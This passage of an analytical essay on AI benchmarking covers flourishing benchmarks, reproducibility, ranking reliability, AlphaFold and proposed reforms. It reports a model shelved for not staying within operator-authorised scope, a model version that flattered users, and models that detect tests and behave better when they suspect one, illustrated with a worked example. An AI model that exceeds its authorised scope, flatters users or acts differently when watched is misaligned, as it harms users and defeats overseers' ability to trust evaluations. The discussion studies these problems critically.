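The Flourishing AI Benchmark shows more plainly how much depends on who chooses the criteria. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) scored 28 models on 1,229 questions, and the best got 72 out of 100. The benchmark covers seven areas of life. Six of them (character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health and financial stability) come from work by Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program.

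The seventh area is faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regards religious community, like family, work and education, as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it. Gloo, the company that directed the project, added faith as a separate area, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Faith was one of the three areas where models did worst.

The choice can change the overall score a lot. The benchmark combines the areas with a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root, so one low score pulls the total down more than in an ordinary average. If a model scores 75 in six areas and 35 in faith, its total is about 67. Without the seventh area, it would be 75. A devout user might think the lower figure describes the model better and an atheist might think the higher one does, even if both accept the calculations. The score measures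 how well a model fits Gloo's idea of a good life, which is useful to people who share that idea.

Neither benchmark tracks what happens in people's lives. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that current tests of flourishing mostly consist of single questions and answers, and that researchers need quick measures that predict long-term effects. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes contacting willing users days or weeks after a conversation and giving them established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Sturgeon and colleagues also want randomised trials of the behaviours they test.

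Studies like these could provide some of the validation that Lotfi and colleagues find missing. If people who used a chatbot with a high agency score made decisions they were happier with a year later, researchers would have a reason to trust the score. If they didn't, researchers would know to change it. Someone would still have to decide that satisfaction after a year is the outcome that matters, but that choice is easier to discuss in public than the weights in a scoring program.

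### When scores decide releases

In 2026, Anthropic set automated researchers, which are AI systems that do research, to work on ten selected alignment failures, and the systems mitigated all ten. This supports the view that at least parts of alignment can be benchmarked. The usual method of trying a change, checking the score and trying again seems to work on alignment once somebody has defined the failure well enough to measure it. But mitigating a failure doesn't mean eliminating it, and the result isn't evidence about failures that nobody had thought to select.

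The other event shows that companies sometimes act on such tests. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its operators had authorised. In 2025 OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts, but this time test results about the model's behaviour apparently outweighed the commercial reasons to release it.

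Whether a model stays within its authorised scope is one of the easier parts of alignment to test, because an operator can write the limits down beforehand, like the rules of Go. Fairness is harder to specify in advance. A model could respect every limit and still harm people in ways its operator had authorised, so passing the test would show that the model obeys its operator but little about whether it is aligned with anyone else's values.

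Once a release depends on a test, a company also has more reason to train its models to pass it, which brings all the problems of Goodhart's law. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which further weakens alignment tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises four out of five tests, the measured rate will be 2%, and developers will think the model breaks the rule a fifth as often as it does.

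A program can't pretend to play Go better than it can, but a model that can predict what its testers want can behave better in a test than it does elsewhere. That would be true even if everyone agreed on the standard, so this may be a deeper difference from Go than the one Lotfi and colleagues describe. Good results therefore deserve less trust than bad ones, although a bad result can also mislead if the model detected that the situation was staged and responded as if it were a game.

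## Would AI research do better with fewer benchmarks, or different ones?

Even strong critics of benchmarks rarely want to abolish them. Lotfi and colleagues, who think the field loses good ideas because of benchmarks, describe their proposals as hedges, not as a replacement for them. The disagreement is over how much scores should count in publishing and funding decisions, and what the tests should contain. The answers depend partly on what AI research would lose if scores counted for less.

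### Shared data, shared code and competition

The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, makes the most ambitious case for benchmarks. He thinks AI has advanced so fast because machine-learning researchers have come to share data, share code that anyone can rerun, and compete on public tasks with a leaderboard. These practices produce what he calls "frictionless reproducibility", which means that a researcher who hears about a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change something, and post a new score for others to beat.

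Donoho argues that progress is much slower if any of the three is missing:

| Missing practice | What researchers can't do | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Focus on one defined task | Open-ended exploration of a dataset |
| Shared code | Build on each other's methods | Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings |
| Shared data | Test their methods on the same cases | Clinical research with private patient records |

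The history of AI partly supports him, since researchers had no agreed way to tell whose approach worked before the DARPA contests of 1987. Other fields still have the problems he describes. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a check of published studies in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced.

But broken code is a reason to share better code, which doesn't require a leaderboard. Donoho answers that competition makes people care about rerunning each other's work. This is plausible, but his evidence consists of examples and his own experience rather than a measurement. Machine learning also had other advantages, including more computing power. He estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times as much of it as when smartphones first spread.

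His argument also fits today's leading models poorly, because their developers keep the training data and much of the code secret. Benjamin Recht, who led the team that rebuilt the ImageNet test, points out in *metascience of pull requests* (2025) that researchers can learn only so much even from a model anyone can download if they don't know what it was trained on. Competition between the big laboratories therefore looks more like the Netflix contest than the open exchange Donoho admires.

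Donoho thinks, according to one of his footnotes, that other designs that needed less computing power and were easier to explain than AlexNet could have produced the same jump in the 2012 ImageNet contest. If somebody had entered one, investment might have gone to that design instead. Donoho takes this to mean that the three practices matter more than deep learning itself. But it also supports the critics' case, because if he is right, one contest result steered a decade of investment towards a method that won partly because of who entered.

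### Why rankings can be reliable when scores are not

Statistical theory gave little reason to expect benchmarks to work as well as they have. Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The textbook rule is to keep test data hidden, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

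Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, even though so much reuse should have produced systems that were good at the test and little else. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which contestants can see a public ranking throughout but a separate test, used only once, decides the winner. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) found that models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, even with noisy images from the web.

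Hardt concludes that a benchmark's useful product is the ranking of models, not their scores. Wrong labels, for example, can distort the scores without changing the ranking. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no, and a random 10% of the official answers are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 82%, because out of every 100 questions it gets credit for 81 of its 90 right answers and one of its 10 wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time will score 86%, so the better model still ranks higher even though both scores are too low.

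This works only if the errors in the labels are random. If the labellers make the same mistakes as one of the models, that model gets an unfair advantage. When the errors are random, checking the labels can even be wasteful. According to his group's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, people with unreliable labellers should collect one label per example and spend the rest of the budget on more examples.

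Hardt thinks that rankings of language models are much less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models differ in how much text resembling the test they saw in training, so a weaker model may win because it was better prepared. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before the test.
- Benchmarks now combine many tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of the top models depend on who else takes part.
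- Models are becoming better than the people who grade them, and models used as judges favour themselves. When a new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best statistical correction saves no more than half of the human grading.

The second problem is easy to reproduce. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place across five tasks, and model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two. A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.6, so A leads. Now add model C, which is worse than both on the first three tasks but comes between B and A on the other two. A's average place falls to 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is last overall.

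### Protein structure prediction

The best case for benchmarks comes from biology. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape can take months or years in a laboratory. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested every two years how well computers can predict it:

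1. Laboratories that have determined a structure, or are about to, agree to hold it back and give the organisers the amino acid sequence.
2. The organisers send the sequences to the competing teams, which submit predicted shapes.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

Nobody can train on the answers because nobody has published them, and each round has new questions. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) A prediction that places 40%, 70%, 90% and 100% of them within those distances scores 75.

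For about a decade, the best teams scored roughly 40 or less on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. John Moult, who helped found the contest, considered a score of about 90 comparable to results from laboratory methods.

The score was hardly a proxy, because biologists wanted to know where the atoms are and it compares positions directly. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess the 2020 contest, had tried for about ten years to work out one protein's structure from X-ray data. With AlphaFold's prediction, his group solved it in half an hour. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

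AlphaFold only partly supports Donoho's view. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had shared publicly over five decades, and CASP provided the competition. But DeepMind did not release the code until 2021, after it had won CASP. Lotfi and colleagues also cite AlphaFold in support of their own view, because its design adapted a technique from machine translation. A community of language researchers with its own standards had worked on translation for decades, and nobody could have known that biologists would need the result.

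CASP's main task left many questions about proteins unanswered. AlphaFold 2 predicts one fixed shape, but many proteins change shape as they work, and some have parts with no stable shape. The model doesn't explain how the chain folds, and it wasn't designed to predict the effect of a mutation that changes a single amino acid. The contest may hide some of these gaps, since it can only use proteins whose structure a laboratory has determined. In 2022 the organisers added tests on RNA and on small molecules that bind to proteins, and older methods did better than deep learning on both.

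AI researchers can copy CASP's use of fresh questions more easily than its scoring method. They could, for example, test coding agents on bugs reported after the agents' training ended. Scoring a chatbot's advice is harder because no laboratory will produce a correct answer to compare it with.

### Must ideas survive years of poor scores?

Lotfi and colleagues quote a commentary on Donoho's article in which Recht compares machine learning to a vast evolutionary search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and neglects all the others. Hill climbing means making a small change and keeping it if the score rises. It works badly for an idea that needs several new parts to raise the score, because researchers drop the first parts when they bring no gain.

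Recht thinks this practice has served machine learning well, and he isn't calling for an end to it. But his remark makes the line between the two sorts of goal look more fixed than it is. When somebody builds a test for a goal, researchers can start to pursue it by improving their scores, as happened with reducing flattery and with getting chatbots to stop refusing harmless requests.

Lotfi and colleagues go further, concluding that a field needs ways to keep ideas alive through years of poor scores. Neural networks are their main example. A few researchers kept working on them through two periods when AI funding collapsed, and again when most of the field preferred support vector machines. Another example is the LSTM, a neural network that can retain information from early in a long sequence. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and it attracted few citations for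 about a decade. Voice assistants later used it on a huge scale, and the line of research it sustained led to the design of today's language models.

These examples show that good ideas can spend years out of favour, but they are weaker evidence that benchmarks were the cause. Neural networks first fell out of favour around 1970, long before the field organised itself around shared tests. Benchmarks also helped to revive them. LSTM networks won handwriting recognition contests in 2009, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

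Lotfi and colleagues answer the objection that benchmark-driven research has been so successful that it hardly needs fixing. They reply that this research picked the best ideas from earlier, freer work and has "harvested more than it has planted". They add that future problems such as alignment may differ in kind and might need ideas that nobody is now developing. Their point about credit is fair, but they don't show that the supply of unusual ideas is shrinking. The field has grown so much that even a small share of unconventional work could amount to more than existed in 1997.

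The other objection is that nobody can observe a lost idea, so no evidence could ever refute the argument. Its proponents concede that they can't name the lost ideas, but they compare the situation to conservation. Biologists can't say which extinct species would have proved essential, yet people still accept that many species are worth protecting. The proponents add that the narrowing of research topics can be observed, though they accept that computing costs and company priorities also contribute to it.

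Unlike an extinct species, a published idea can come back. Seppo Linnainmaa described the core of backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors, but the method became popular in AI only after 1986. A field can still lose the people who know how to make an unfashionable method work, and training new ones takes years.

Lotfi and colleagues also argue that acting on their view would waste only some effort if they are wrong, whereas the field may be discarding what it most needs if they are right. This is a good reason to fund some unfashionable work, but it doesn't establish how much, and AI's early decades show that research without agreed standards can be very wasteful.

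### What could change, and at what cost?

The proposed remedies change different parts of the system:

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several review standards in parallel | Which papers get published | More complicated reviewing | Almost none |
| Protected venues and long funding | Who can keep working on an unpopular idea | Some of the work will fail | A few success stories |
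| Tests from real occupations | What developers try to improve | Expert graders | Reveals gaps, but effect on research unknown |
| Tests from real user requests | What developers try to improve | Private data and unreliable AI graders | Reveals gaps, but effect on research unknown |
| Field trials | What counts as proof that a system helps | Time and participants | Has contradicted benchmark results |
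| Lists of problems without scores | What researchers consider important | Nobody can tell when a problem is solved | None |

The case for different benchmarks is stronger than the case for fewer. Some harms shrank after researchers started to measure them, while nobody has shown that giving scores less weight saved a good idea. The difference is partly because nobody has properly tested the first two remedies.

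#### Changing how people judge research

Conference reviewers normally combine several criteria into one judgement. A paper that gets 9 for novelty and 3 for its results averages 6, and loses to a paper that gets 7 for both. Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to rank papers separately by each criterion and accept the best from every list. They also suggest drawing lots between papers of nearly equal quality.

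A lottery may do less harm than it seems, because review committees already often disagree. When NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A conference could test the new rules the same way, by having one committee follow the usual instructions and the other use several separate rankings, then comparing what became of the papers a few years later.

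Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes that reviewers judge a paper by whether its idea predicts something observable. For example, one technique trains a model on blends of two pictures. If the idea behind it is right, the model's answer should change smoothly as one picture fades into the other. A small laboratory can check this without setting a benchmark record. He cites three well-known papers that took this approach. They show that such research can succeed, but also that it could already succeed under the existing rules.

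Protected venues and long-term funding help researchers keep going when reviewers are unimpressed. The best example is probably CIFAR, a Canadian institute that began funding a small group around Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, when neural networks were unpopular. But people remember this programme because it succeeded, and to judge how well such funding works, we would also need to know about the similar programmes that failed.

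Lotfi and colleagues also cite an analysis of 65 million papers and patents, which found that small teams more often disrupted existing lines of research, while large teams developed them. But small teams may choose different problems, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if a funder paid for more small teams. The proposal's main weakness is that nobody can tell a neglected good idea from one that people ignore for good reason. Lotfi and colleagues accept this and suggest supporting ideas for a limited time, then reviewing the results.

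#### Tests from real work

OpenAI's GDPval takes tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. The Remote Labor Index uses complete projects from freelancing websites, and people compare an agent's work with what a human freelancer delivered, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

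The first results of these tests were far apart. In September 2025, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professionals in just under half of comparisons. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Those projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, and many involved video, 3D models or design, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that a test made up of real work can still be a poor guide to how much other work AI can do. Both figures are far out of date as measures of ability.

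#### Tests from real requests

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench* from more than 10 million requests that people made to their AI assistants. They grouped the requests by similarity, and developers turned common types into 100 tasks. Each task involves realistically disorganized files, emails and calendars, some of them out of date. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement, including safety requirements such as not revealing private information.

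In a November 2026 test of 12 models in five harnesses, GPT-6 Astra did best. It passed 62.5% of attempts, but it passed all three attempts at the same task only 48.8% of the time. Across all models, 9.9% of the attempts that got everything else right broke a safety requirement. Someone who relies on an assistant every day would want to know how consistently it succeeds and how often it breaks safety requirements, which a single accuracy score would not show.

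But starting from real requests did not make the scoring valid. In one task, the assistant has to choose a restaurant that suits a whole group. It chose correctly in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because it didn't name all the files it had relied on. The request did ask for them, but many users would have been satisfied with a correct choice of restaurant. Some safety results have a similar problem. One task requires a plan for picking up a child from school, and an answer that doesn't mention the child counts as unsafe even though it may only be incomplete.

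GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the tasks and was also one of the models tested, finishing third. It agreed with human graders on about 90% of the individual requirements they checked. But when the researchers had 40 unchanged answers judged repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The top three models were only 1.1 points apart, so their order means very little. Some of the researchers also maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses, which had the highest average by a negligible margin.

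User requests are also a limited guide to what people need, because people mostly ask an assistant for things they think it can do. A benchmark built from popular requests may miss help that nobody has thought to ask for.

#### Field trials

The strongest reason to run a field trial is that it can measure whether people are better off. The trials with patients and programmers described earlier both produced results that people had not expected from the models' benchmark scores. But a trial can take so long that developers have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

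Epoch AI describes a more extreme approach, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. A café includes all the messy parts of a business that a benchmark designer might leave out. But it is a single case, and its profits depend on its location and the weather as well as the agent. Epoch AI expects more experiments of this kind, perhaps as a series of case studies. These would help a developer find out what goes wrong, but they would be a poor way to decide which of two similar models is better.

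#### Problems without scores

AI2050, a philanthropic programme co-chaired by Eric Schmidt and James Manyika, does not use scores. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* sets out ten problems, including the safety and control of very capable AI, fair access to its benefits, and what it means to be human once machines do most of the work. Critics say benchmarks neglect many of these problems. Manyika also invites work on them from outside computer science.

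A list of problems can influence a field without a leaderboard. Mathematicians spent much of the twentieth century on the 23 problems that David Hilbert set out in 1900. But most of Hilbert's problems were precise enough for a proof to settle. AI2050 counts a problem as solved if researchers solve it, make "dramatic advances" on it, or make enough progress to stay well ahead of new difficulties. By that standard, two reasonable people could disagree in 2026 about whether AI safety is solved.
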